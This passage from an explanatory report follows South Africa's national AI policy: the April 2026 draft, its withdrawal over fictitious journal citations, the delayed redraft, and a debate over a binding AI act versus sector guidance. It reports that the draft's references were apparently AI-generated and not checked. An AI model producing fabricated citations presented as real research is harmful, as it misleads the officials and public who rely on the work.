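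The department also wanted to make cross-border data transfers easier, in line with the African free trade area, while preventing a repeat of "colonial-era data extraction practices". It recommended foreign cloud services for computing, then set out "a contrary view" that relying on them would put sensitive data at risk, without choosing between the two.

The timetable was already slipping when the draft policy came out, ten days after the end of the government's 2025/26 financial year. The department had planned to finish the policy and publish draft rules on unacceptable risks within that year. Rules for high-risk uses and funding for the new bodies were due in 2026/27. The department described the policy as a basis for regulations and "potentially" for legislation, which was more open to an act than its official Dumisani Sondlo had been in October 2025.

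### Withdrawal and redraft

The draft lasted 16 days. News24 found that several of the academic journals it cited did not exist, and the minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it on 26 April. According to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), he said the most plausible explanation was that "AI-generated citations were included without proper verification" and promised consequences for those responsible. DLA Piper says at least 10% of the academic references were fictitious. In September Malatsi gave a fuller account, which Whitehead (2026) reported under the headline *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*.

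The department had presented the policy as evidence-based, but the false references left readers unable to tell which parts rested on real research. They also raised doubts about whether a department that had not checked its own bibliography was ready to oversee audits of complex AI systems. Some of the proposals, such as an ombudsperson, may still be good ideas even if no journal article supports them.

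The formal withdrawal took longer. Cabinet approved it in early June, and the gazette notice was dated 12 June (ITWeb, *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted*, 2026). By then the original deadline for comments had passed. The law firm Fasken points out in *The hallucinatory irony of it all* (2026) that the 2024 framework, which Timcke and colleagues had found too vague about who should do what, still stands and will shape the next draft.

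Malatsi appointed an independent panel of experts in May and aimed for a revised policy by January 2027, according to Reuters' *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (2026). *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy* (van Rooyen, 2026) reported that the government changed its approach in July, planning to issue guidelines and leave individual sectors to write their own AI strategies. The April draft had also planned sector strategies, but alongside strong central institutions. The redraft is still unpublished, so it is unclear how many of those institutions will remain.

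The date has since moved again. As of late October, the drafting team was working towards a 30 November deadline, and the redraft was due before cabinet by March 2027, with public comment to follow, according to van Rooyen (2026), in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*. Even if cabinet approves the text on time, a comment period as long as the last one would push a final policy to mid-2027 at the earliest, past the AU's end-of-2026 date for having national strategies in place.

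Searches found no published comment by Hlomani on the framework, the draft, its withdrawal or the redraft. His article calling for a South African AI strategy predates all four.

### Binding law or sector guidance?

In late November, the officials responsible for the redraft told Parliament's communications committee that they had no mandate to brief it. Whitehead (2026), in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*, reports that MPs were considering a dedicated AI act. Such an act would differ from the course the government chose in July and would be closer to the framework act Hlomani proposed in his article.

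The best argument for sector guidance is that a law's effectiveness depends on the people who enforce it. The OECD advises governments with limited capacity to strengthen existing laws and regulators before creating new ones. A health regulator already knows how hospitals work and can learn about AI faster than a new AI authority can learn about hospitals. Existing regulators can also act now, while a new law could take years to pass and its enforcement more years to staff. DLA Piper likewise wants South Africa to build on its data protection system and avoid duplicate rules.

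Kenya's experience with Worldcoin, a project that collected biometric data for digital identity, supports part of this argument. Yilma and Wodajo summarise research by Grace Mutung'u, Aaron Martin and Magdalena Brewczynska, who found several breaches of Kenya's 2019 Data Protection Act. The conduct was already unlawful, but the authorities struggled to enforce the law, particularly on data deletion, and a separate AI act would not have solved that problem by itself.

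The best argument for binding law is that guidance cannot compel anyone. An ombudsperson who relies on a guideline can ask a bank to explain why its system refused a loan, but the bank can decline. Companies that care about their reputation may follow guidelines, but they are probably not the ones that most need supervision.

Sector-by-sector guidance also leaves a gap for general-purpose models. The same model can mark homework, advise a patient and write computer code, so no sector regulator is responsible for the model itself. Most of these models come from abroad. The OECD lists two main ways for governments to influence foreign systems, taxing their local revenue and setting conditions for market access. Either would normally require legislation.

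A short act could deal with these problems without creating seven institutions. It could require notice, explanation and appeal for high-stakes decisions, give existing regulators the power to inspect AI systems, and make one of them responsible for general-purpose models. Sector guidelines could then supply the detail. The regulators would still need money and trained staff, and South Africa has not yet published a plan for either.
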